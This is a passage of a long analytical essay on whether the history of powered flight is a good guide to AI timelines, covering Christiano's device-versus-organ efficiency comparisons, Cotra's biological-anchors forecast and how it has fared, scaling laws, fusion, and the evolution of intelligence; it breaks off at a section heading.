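In 2024 Eric Chang, Diana Chin and David Lentink described PigeonBot II, a robot with real pigeon feathers in its wings and tail, and no rudder. Its controller senses unwanted motion and changes the shape of the wings and tail in response. They tuned it in a turbulent wind tunnel, then flew the robot outdoors. The experiment shows that such reflexes are enough to keep a bird-shaped machine steady. This is good evidence that birds use them, though it does not rule out that birds do something else as well. The Wrights had dealt with their own version of the stability problem in 1902 by adding a vertical tail.

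## How other engineered devices compare with their natural counterparts

Daniel Kokotajlo called the precedent of flight weak evidence because nobody had checked whether it was typical. AI Impacts had already planned to check. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 problems that both engineers and evolution have worked on, such as jumping, pumping blood, detecting light and sticking to surfaces. For each problem, the group wanted to know how long engineers took to match nature, how efficient the first machines that matched it were, and how closely those machines resembled nature's design. In November 2026 the project's page still described it as unfinished and without results. In 2020 the group published a related comparison of two flying animals and nine aircraft. The best aircraft used two to eight times as much energy as the best animal to move a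 given weight a given distance.

Aircraft may still have surpassed birds, depending on what "surpass" means. A machine can have higher peak performance, doing better on one measure, such as speed, however much energy or material it uses. It can be more efficient, getting the same result from less energy or material. Or it can do everything the organism does, including growing, repairing itself and reproducing. Machines easily win on peak performance, since a family car outruns a cheetah and a tower crane lifts more than an elephant, but no machine does everything that even a bacterium does.

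The flight argument relies mostly on peak performance, but a large enough gap in efficiency matters too. Electricity for a computer 10,000 times less efficient than the brain costs about $14 an hour, but for one a million times less efficient it would cost $1,400 an hour.

### Christiano's comparison

The efficiency figures that have most influenced AI forecasting come from informal notes that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in about 2018. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) credits him with the comparison and uses it in a forecast of transformative AI (TAI).

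Christiano estimated how much energy or mass a device and its natural counterpart each need to reach a given level of performance. He also compared the energy needed to make them. For a device, he converted the price to energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour. For an organ, he counted the food energy in its fats and proteins, which he thought was most of the energy needed to build it. The payback period in the table is how long a system must run to collect or store as much energy as it took to make.

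| Device | Measure | Orders of magnitude, compared with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1–2 worse |
| Solar power | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar power | Payback period | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | 2 worse |
| V100 (an AI chip from 2017) | Operations per watt | 1–2 worse |
| V100 | Energy to manufacture | 4 worse |
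| Photodetector | Overall performance for its power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 worse |

He concluded that engineered devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their natural counterparts, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four orders of magnitude. The gap was smaller and more consistent than he had expected.

The dialysis machine shows how rough these figures are. It draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week. Christiano put the average at 170 watts. He did not know how much energy the kidneys use, so he guessed from their share of the body's mass:

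kidneys: 0.5% of 80 watts ≈ 0.5 watts

ratio: 170 ÷ 0.5 = 340

However, kidneys use much more energy for their weight than most tissue does. Physiologists attribute about 7 or 8 percent of the body's resting energy use to them, or roughly 6 watts, which reduces the ratio to about 28. The comparison also errs in the other direction, because dialysis removes much less waste than two healthy kidneys do and makes none of their hormones.

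To compare manufacturing costs, Christiano assumed that a $15,000 dialysis machine could serve 15 patients. That is $1,000 per patient, or 20,000 kilowatt-hours at his exchange rate. A 150-gram kidney contains about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour of food energy, so the figure for each patient's share of the machine is nearly 100,000 times as high. He reduced this ratio to about 10,000 because he suspected that dialysis machines were overpriced. The price of a machine also covers wages, patents and profit, while the kidney's figure includes only food. Christiano recognised that his method might exaggerate nature's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

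The comparison for solar power depends heavily on the exchange rate. Christiano calculated that, at $1 per watt, a solar plant takes 4,000 days to generate as much energy as went into building it, compared with half a day for the fastest-growing water plants. Studies that measure the energy directly find that panels take about a year, which reduces the gap from a factor of 8,000 to about 700.

Some of the rows are out of date. The photodetector figure relies on a camera sensor from 2003, and Christiano's notes list phone cameras at 10 million pixels and the eye at 100 million. Phones with 200 million pixels have been on sale since 2022. For artificial hearts, Christiano cited a 6-kilogram pump and thought the power needed was much less than 50 watts. The HeartMate 3, which assists the left side of the heart and won US approval in 2017, weighs about 200 grams without its batteries and draws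 around 5 watts, compared with Christiano's figure of 2 watts for the left side of a natural heart.

AI chips have improved as well. Christiano assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, which made it 300 times as efficient as the V100. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has an advertised peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 1,000 watts. On his estimate, the brain is 22 times as efficient as the B200, or about 55 times if the chip achieves 40 percent of its peak, the share implied by his figure for the V100. But these ratios depend heavily on the brain estimate. If the brain performs only 10¹³ operations per second, the low end of the range in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, the B200 is already more efficient.

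Christiano worried that his sample was unrepresentative, and was unsure what a representative one would be. Nobody sells a hopelessly inefficient artificial organ, so the comparison leaves out some of the worst cases. He also left out the liver's chemical work because biologists had not described it well enough to copy, and noted that the functions hardest to engineer may tend to be the ones that are poorly described. The bias therefore favours engineers, although several errors in individual rows favour nature.

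The table moderately supports the flight argument. A kidney filters blood through about a million tiny units, each of which then recovers most of the water and salt. A dialysis machine pumps blood past a membrane with a prepared fluid on the other side. This design is much simpler, but it keeps people alive, and a hospital can easily supply the energy it needs.

### From devices to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra used the comparison in the best-known forecast of transformative AI. She estimated how much compute training it would take with the algorithms of 2020, and then when someone could afford that much, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets.

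Cotra began with the brain's rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Christiano's figures suggested that an artificial equivalent might need several hundred times more, but an AI system that does paid work can do without many abilities that evolution needed to provide. After weighing these and other considerations, she settled on ten times the brain's rate, with a wide margin of error. Her main estimates then use this formula:

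training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term is the horizon length. It measures how much experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Someone predicting the next word finds out in about a second, but someone running a company may have to wait years. Cotra estimated that a suitable network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which would require around 10¹³ data points. With a horizon of 32 seconds:

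10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Her full calculation, which uses probability distributions instead of single numbers, gives about 10³¹. She was very unsure of the horizon length, so she divided this approach into three. She then added three estimates based on other biological quantities, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be the right guide:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
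|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, seconds to minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, hours to days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, about a year per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
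| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time. She assumed each had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

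The lifetime anchor depends most directly on Christiano's table. A brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, but Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000. One of her reasons was that training a model is more like manufacturing a device than running it, and Christiano had found larger gaps in manufacturing. She also noted that GPT-3 needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and that babies may be born with useful knowledge. She called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary. The manufacturing argument is the weakest of these reasons, since Christiano found those gaps largely by comparing prices with calories, and there is no clear reason for the same ratio to apply to training.

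She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent, partly because companies could already afford much of the computing it required and had not produced transformative AI. For the same reason, she ruled out the lowest values, which raised the anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

Kokotajlo complained that 5 percent was too little. Inventors achieved flight at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and didn't need engines a thousand times better. Whether to expect the same of AI depends on what training compute resembles. Rough parity might be enough if it is like an engine's power-to-weight ratio, but if it is like energy use, Christiano's table suggests that engineers will need much more of it than nature did.

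### How the forecast has fared

The model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 percent before 2030 and 47 percent before 2050, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her own median in 2020 was about 2050, close to the model's. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

The median year in Cotra's forecast is still far off, so only the inputs can be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 assessment by the blogger Scott Alexander, credits Cotra with roughly predicting the growth in spending on AI and the fall in the price of computing. But she badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Relying mainly on one study of image classifiers, she expected about 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 200 percent.

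In Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it, effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. According to a 2025 review by John Crox, it actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, so the errors compound quickly.

| | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 3.6 times | about 2,200 times |
| Measured | 10.7 times | about 1.5 million times |

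When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, its estimate for human-level AI came out at 2030.

If growth continues at these rates, nature's lead in efficiency delays the forecast date by only a few years. In Cotra's model, raising the AI system's computing rate tenfold raises the training compute about a hundredfold, because a larger network also needs more data. If she had applied Christiano's typical gap in full, multiplying the brain's rate by 300 instead of 10, training would take about 1,000 times as much compute. That is roughly three years of growth at the measured rate, or five and a half at the rate she assumed.

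David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whose point Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, questioned whether the comparison belonged in the forecast. He argued that comparisons with kidneys and leaves provide no information about how good machine-learning algorithms were in 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. He is right about kidneys and leaves. The figures for chips do change with time, and Christiano thought they had improved by about one order of magnitude every five years, but they measure hardware, and Cotra needed to know about algorithms. Her comparisons of AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing were more relevant. For example, she thought it reasonable to call AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, about as sophisticated as a bee.

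*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) criticizes the whole method more harshly, arguing that people can't get good numbers by averaging guesses about a process they don't understand. Its main example is the evolution anchor, which it faults because the computing that individual nematodes did has no bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander had already replied that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result. The critic rejects this reply, comparing it to trusting an economist whose forecast allows for both the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens.

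The nematodes are less of a problem if the evolution anchor serves only as a ceiling, because a ceiling can be too high and still be valid. Karnofsky defends the report in roughly this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. But Cotra also gave the anchor a 10 percent weight in her forecast, which an overestimate would distort.

### Whether engineers use nature's methods

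Julian Vincent of the University of Bath and four colleagues tried to measure whether engineers get their results the way nature does, which efficiency figures don't measure, in *Biomimetics: its practice and theory* (2006). They used TRIZ, a system that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller developed by studying patents. TRIZ treats an invention as the solution to a conflict. For example, making a beam stronger usually makes it heavier. TRIZ lists 40 principles that inventors use to resolve such conflicts, such as dividing an object into separate parts.

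Vincent's team examined about 500 biological phenomena and identified some 2,500 conflicts that living things had resolved. They sorted the conflicting features into six groups: substance, structure, space, time, energy and information. For each pairing of groups, they compared the principles used in biology with those used in technology. The average similarity was 0.12, where 1 means identical. They found that technology solves problems largely by changing energy use, while biology relies more on information and structure.

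An insect makes both its hard jaws and the soft membranes at its joints mainly from protein and a fibre called chitin, and gets different properties by changing how it arranges and bonds them. An engineer would probably choose a different material for each part and use whatever heat and pressure those materials required.

The 12 percent figure is much less exact than it looks, because someone had to judge which principle each biological example illustrates, and another team might have judged differently. The principles came from patents, so they may describe living things poorly. The study measures how similar the solutions are, so it cannot show that biology's methods are unnecessary for any particular task.

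With those limits, the result fits the flight argument, because engineers apparently solve many of nature's problems without using nature's principles. It also suggests caution, because engineers usually use more energy in place of intricate structure. That works well for pushing something through the air, but it might work less well for intelligence if intelligence depends mostly on structure and information.

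### Machines that copy themselves

Adrian Bowyer, one of Vincent's co-authors, has worked on self-replication, for which nobody has found such a substitute. In 2005 he started RepRap, a project to design a 3D printer that could print its own parts. Three years later a RepRap machine printed the plastic parts for a second one, which were about half of its parts, not counting fasteners. People had to buy the motors, circuit boards and metal rods, then assemble the machine. Counting parts also overstates the printer's achievement, because a plastic bracket is much easier to make than a motor or a microchip.

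The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about an hour from sugar, water and a few salts. Its genome has 4.6 million base pairs, or a little over a megabyte of data. It uses those instructions to build its own outer wall, its chemical machinery and the tools that make the machinery.

Engineers have had a theory of self-reproducing machines since the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that such a machine needs a description of itself, a constructor that follows the description, and a copier that gives the offspring its own copy. Cells turned out to work in much the same way. In 1980 a NASA study proposed a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would build more factories from lunar soil, but nobody has built one.

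Self-copying is therefore an exception to the pattern in Christiano's table, where engineers get a comparable result from a simpler design that uses more energy. More power does not help a printer make a microchip. The closest people have come to building a self-copying machine is industry as a whole, which makes all its own equipment but needs millions of workers and suppliers.

Weak demand may explain some of this. A company that wants a thousand printers can order them from a factory, so it has little reason to pay for one that reproduces. AI developers also have little need for self-reproduction, because they can copy a trained network as a file and buy the chips it runs on.

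## Whether intelligence has simple principles that engineers can use, as flight does

Critics of the comparison say that flight has simple physics and that intelligence has nothing like it. Their claim about flight could mean that a short theory of flight exists, that engineers knew the theory before they succeeded, or that they could make up for poor design by increasing engine power alone. Only the first is wholly true. Joukowski's formula for lift fits on one line, but he published it three years after the Wrights flew. Extra engine power made up for mediocre wings and propellers but did not improve control.

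So critics who point out that nobody has a theory of intelligence have not yet shown that AI differs from flight. Rodney Brooks, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, make the stronger claim that AI developers will not reach human-level intelligence with more of what they already have. In effect, they deny that any quantity in AI works as engine power did in flight. Researchers can partly check this by measurement.

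### Scaling laws

The closest thing AI has to a law of lift is a scaling law, a formula fitted to measurements that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

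In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a finite network, and the third is for having finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink. Hoffmann's team published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

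For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The table compares Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with almost as much compute, and with a hypothetical network that has as many parameters as the brain has synapses and is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

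| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Brain-sized network | 100 trillion | 1.7 billion | 0.007 | 1.069 | 2.77 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but a lower predicted loss, and it did better on most of DeepMind's tests. The brain-sized network has a much higher predicted loss than GPT-3, whose predicted loss is 2.00 and which took a third as much compute. The prediction for the brain-sized network extrapolates far beyond the models Hoffmann's team trained, so the exact figure is unreliable. But in any formula of this form, a larger network cannot reduce the data penalty. If Daniel Kokotajlo's key variables are size and training time, developers have to increase both.

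The returns also diminish. With the best split of compute between size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above E, so halving that loss takes about 90 times as much compute. The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024, their total for Chinchilla was 1.97, close to the original, but their value for E was 1.82.

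### From prediction error to abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average error over a vast number of guesses. That average can fall because the model has become better at arithmetic or because it has become better at guessing common phrases. The formula does not distinguish these cases, so developers can't use it to predict which abilities the next model will have.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks to see how closely abilities follow loss. Performance on only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret. The relationship also depended on the text used to measure loss. Among models with the same loss on ordinary web text, those trained on one collection of documents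 were better at answering questions in a conversation. But among models with the same loss on computer code, those trained on a different collection did better.

Some of this disorder comes from the experiments. Lourie and his colleagues compared two sets of models on the same tasks and found that one common-sense test gave an erratic curve in the first set and a clean one in the second. A reading test seemed to show no trend only because the models' losses were too close together. The 39 percent figure therefore describes one set of experiments, and the share of abilities that change predictably with loss could well be higher.

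Other researchers have had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law describes accuracy on several popular benchmarks if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) proposed laws for tasks in which a model has to write out an answer, such as solving mathematical problems, and used cheap models to predict how often the most expensive one would succeed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even if researchers change the network's size or architecture. If that is right, a better architecture mostly helps by lowering the loss, which more compute would also do.

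That applies only to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the second stage. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, an engineer who knows only the power of an aircraft's engine can work out a limit on the aircraft's weight but not whether it can turn.

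A scaling law also holds only for a given way of building and training models. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own unpublished code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A scaling law with fixed constants predicts slower progress unless compute grows much faster than before.

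*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less surprising explanation for the jump. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem, so it could use two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power at once. gw does not claim to know that this happened. If it did, the jump partly confirms that size and data matter, since progress was slow while OpenAI could not increase them. It also shows that chips alone were not enough, because OpenAI first had to fix whatever was stopping larger runs from working.

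### Theory after practice

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case that a short theory of learning exists. They do not claim to have the theory yet. They say engineers still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. They point out that thermodynamics came after steam engines, as aerodynamic theory came after aeroplanes. They expect a "mechanics" of learning that describes averages over a whole network, much as the theory of gases describes pressure without following each molecule.

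Researchers studying an artificial neural network have an advantage over those studying a brain, because they can record every parameter at every step of training. But billions of parameters interact in ways that depend on data nobody can describe simply.

Some short results have emerged anyway, including one about step size in gradient descent. If we picture the network's error as a valley with curvature s, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. When ηs is 0.5, each step halves the distance, but when ηs is 2.2, each step overshoots and lands 20 percent farther away on the opposite side. So one might expect training to fail whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η.

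In experiments where each step uses all the training data, the curvature typically rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. The overshooting pushes the network toward flatter parts of the valley, which keeps the training stable. This pattern occurs in several quite different kinds of network and has a partial explanation, but it concerns training and doesn't predict what a network will be able to do afterwards.

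Simon and his colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found by measurement and explained later. They acknowledge that nobody knows why loss follows a power law, or what determines the exponents in general. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer for the data term in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict its exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens in a body of text fades with the distance between them, and from how much easier the next token becomes to predict as a model sees more of the preceding text. Roughly, more training data lets a model detect fainter correlations and so use words farther back.

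The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched experiments with small language models on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This suggests that the exponent depends at least partly on language itself, so a better network design may not change it much. The theory covers only prediction error, and nobody has a theory that explains why a model with a certain loss can write a proof.

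### Fusion and self-copying robots

In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, a reader called Bucky offered fusion power as a field where people knew the key variables and still did not succeed quickly. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei together, which releases energy. The British engineer John Lawson worked out the basic requirement in 1955. For the usual fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, a modern version is approximately:

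density × temperature × confinement time > 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

The condition for getting net energy from fusion, which depends partly on confinement time (how long the hot fuel holds its heat), can be written in one line, and physicists knew it before they had built a serious reactor. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to customers. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet that its lasers had hit with 2.05 megajoules, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

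Kokotajlo and another reader, Veedrac, then disagreed about whether enough temperature and pressure could make up for poor control of the fuel. Bombs are good evidence that they can. In November 1952 American physicists set off a large fusion explosion by crushing the fuel with an atomic bomb, less than two years after thinking of the design. The Sun is cruder still. Its core produces under 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, but the Sun is so large that gravity holds the fuel together without any control system.

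A power station can't use either method. The leading type of reactor is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets keep the fuel away from the walls. In the standard formula, which physicists fitted to data from many tokamaks, confinement time is proportional to heating power raised to −0.69. If an operator doubles the heating and changes nothing else, the confinement time falls by 38 percent because the fuel leaks heat faster. The temperature rises by only 24 percent, and the product in Lawson's condition falls by 23 percent. Increasing the reactor's size helps much more. Doubling its radius nearly quadruples the confinement time, but also makes the reactor far more expensive.

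Kokotajlo and Veedrac also argued about whether tiny self-copying robots show that scale cannot always replace understanding. Such robots do seem to show this. Much of the difficulty comes from their size, because a robot the size of a bacterium has no room for the larger, cruder mechanisms that engineers usually fall back on. But RepRap's much larger printers can't fully copy themselves either, so size isn't the only obstacle. The size constraint, at least, doesn't apply to human-level AI.

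The examples of fusion and the robots suggest that we can test any supposed key variable by checking whether the problem gets easier as the variable grows, over a range that engineers can afford.

| | Powered flight | Fusion power | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a short theory? | Yes | Yes, for the basic condition | For some aspects of training |
| Did engineers have it early? | No | Yes | No |
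| Does increasing one quantity make up for poor design? | Mostly, but not for control | Size helps, at great cost; heating alone does not | Compute lowers loss, if there is enough data |

Fusion engineers had a theory early but have made slow progress, while the Wrights succeeded without one. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the third row matters more for AI timelines than the other two.

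The history of language models mostly supports a "yes" in that row. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study, found that algorithms improved quickly but that added compute contributed even more to performance. An exception appeared in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and his colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The two predicted tokens near the start of a passage about equally well, but LSTMs fell behind further on because they made poor use of distant words. Adding parameters did not close the gap, so the problem looks more like the Wrights' problem with control than their problem with weight.

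Improving data may take as much ingenuity as improving architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of the public recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. These results probably understate what the recipes contributed, because the largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3. Many design improvements do little in small models and help much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

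So growth in compute reduces the insight a developer needs to reach a given level, as Kokotajlo says, but it also makes some insights more valuable.

### How often flight and intelligence evolved

How often an ability has evolved is also evidence of how simple it is to produce. Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence evolved once. An ability that evolves repeatedly can probably be produced in many ways, while one that evolves only once in hundreds of millions of years may depend on a rare combination of features. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, acknowledges that arguments from human-like intelligence rely on a sample of one.

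The count is less informative than it looks, because people made it so early. Our species is about 300,000 years old. Insects were flying by about 325 million years ago, and the next known fliers, the pterosaurs, appeared roughly 100 million years later. An observer who counted the origins of flight 300,000 years after the first one would also have found only one. Humans may also have made a second case less likely by taking over so much of the planet.

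Many components of intelligence have evolved more than once. Crows and apes both make tools, some jays remember where they hid food and how long ago, and octopuses can open jars. The usual objection is that the common ancestor of birds and mammals may already have had most of the necessary circuits, in which case crows and apes count as one origin of intelligence instead of two.

Research published in *Science* in 2025 weakens that objection for birds and mammals. NeuroLogica Blog's *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* (2025) summarises the studies, which compared cells from birds, reptiles and mammals in the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the human cortex. Neurons in circuits with similar functions form in different places and at different times in the embryo, and use very different sets of genes. This is good evidence that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately.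 But the inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, have changed little across vertebrates, and a few other types, including some in the hippocampus, a memory region, also look ancient. All these animals also inherited neurons and synapses. The research suggests that it was not especially hard for a complex brain to evolve from a simple vertebrate one, but does not show how hard it was for the simple brain to evolve.

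In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a deeper problem with arguing that intelligence can't be very hard to produce because even blind evolution produced it. Only an intelligent species can ask how hard intelligence is to produce, so every species that asks will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rare that is.

Suppose there are 10²⁰ suitable planets. If intelligence evolves on one in a hundred, 10¹⁸ planets have observers. If it evolves on one in 10¹⁵, only 100,000 do. In both cases, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so this observation is not evidence for either case.

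Shulman and Bostrom note that this conclusion depends on a disputed question about how observers should reason. The example assumes that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who exist. On a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This would multiply the odds of the easy case by 10¹³, enough to outweigh almost any other evidence.

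Abilities that evolved outside our own line of descent largely avoid the problem of observer selection. Humans could have asked how likely intelligence is to evolve even if crows had never learned to make tools, so the cleverness of crows is evidence that evolution can produce such cleverness without extraordinary luck. This reasoning does not apply to anything crows and humans inherited from a common ancestor. Even if the first neurons arose by an almost impossible accident, every observer with a brain would descend from the animals that had them. Octopuses are therefore especially valuable evidence, because their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain.

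### A simple core or many specialised parts

Steven Byrnes defended a strong version of the view that intelligence has simple principles in *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning and planning algorithm that the human cortex runs and that nobody has yet worked out. He thinks this partly because people with essentially the same brains as prehistoric hunters went on to do quantum physics and run companies, and evolution cannot have prepared separate parts of the brain for those activities.

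Richard Sutton reached a related view from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, and that search and learning, two general methods that use more computation, repeatedly beat those programs. He thought the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and saw this as a reason to build systems that can discover those contents for themselves. Hannun also thought intelligence was too complex to design by hand and wanted it to emerge from something easier to specify, though he hoped for more use of simulated evolution.

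Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, took the opposite view in *The Society of Mind* (1986), arguing that intelligence comes from many diverse, specialised mechanisms and not from any single principle. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a similar view in neuroscience, the hypothesis of evolved modularity, in which the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms and learning mostly adjusts them. The essay contrasts this with the view that the brain is a universal learner, which it traces to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a fairly uniform structure.

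Experiments on ferrets support the idea of a universal learner, at least for the senses. In 2000 a team at MIT led by Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets in which surgeons had redirected nerves from the eyes, soon after birth, to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region came to respond to visual patterns, and the ferrets could use it to see. Learning can evidently also create specialised parts of the brain. Damage to a small area can leave some people unable to read but still able to speak and write, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have supplied a reading module. So when an injury removes one ability and spares the rest, this does not prove that the lost ability had its own evolved module.

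Results in AI would suggest that intelligence has a simple core if one training method worked in unrelated fields with little change, practice in one field improved performance in others, and specialised components became less useful as compute grew. They would suggest that intelligence depends on many parts if loss kept falling but important abilities repeatedly stayed poor until developers built a mechanism for each one.

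*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques AI developers use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. The breadth of what large models can now do supports this view. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 counts somewhat against it, since reinforcement learning added a great deal that loss did not measure. But reinforcement learning is a general method, unlike Minsky's specialised parts. A better objection is that human brains produced the training text, so a simple learner could pick up the results of the brain's specialised parts without having such parts itself.

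The two versions of the simple view also have different consequences for AI timelines. If Pachocki is right, developers already have the main principle, and progress depends largely on compute, data and better training. Byrnes doubts that today's language models have the core he is looking for. He expects that once somebody finds it, a small team with modest computing power could go from unimpressive results to superhuman AI very quickly. On his view, nobody can use the growth of compute to forecast when the missing idea will arrive.

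## Whether success at intelligence can be measured as success at flight can

Critics of the flight comparison also say that flight has a clear measure of success and intelligence does not. A clear measure lets engineers improve a design they don't understand. If a workshop tests two wings, keeps the better one and varies it, the wings will improve even if nobody knows why. The Wrights worked partly like this when they compared over 200 wing shapes in one autumn with no theory of lift.

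This kind of trial and error needs tests that are quick, cheap and accurate. Suppose a test picks the better of two designs with probability p. The number of trials it takes before the result stands out from coin-tossing is roughly:

trials ≈ 1 ÷ (p − ½)²

If p is 75 percent, 16 trials are enough, but if p is 55 percent, it takes about 400.

Hayes and Ford criticised the Turing test because it cannot show which of two failing programs is closer to success. A player who gives himself away in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose, and so will one who gives himself away immediately. The result also depends on how clever the judge is, and judges get better at spotting machines as they see more of them.

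### What counted as flying

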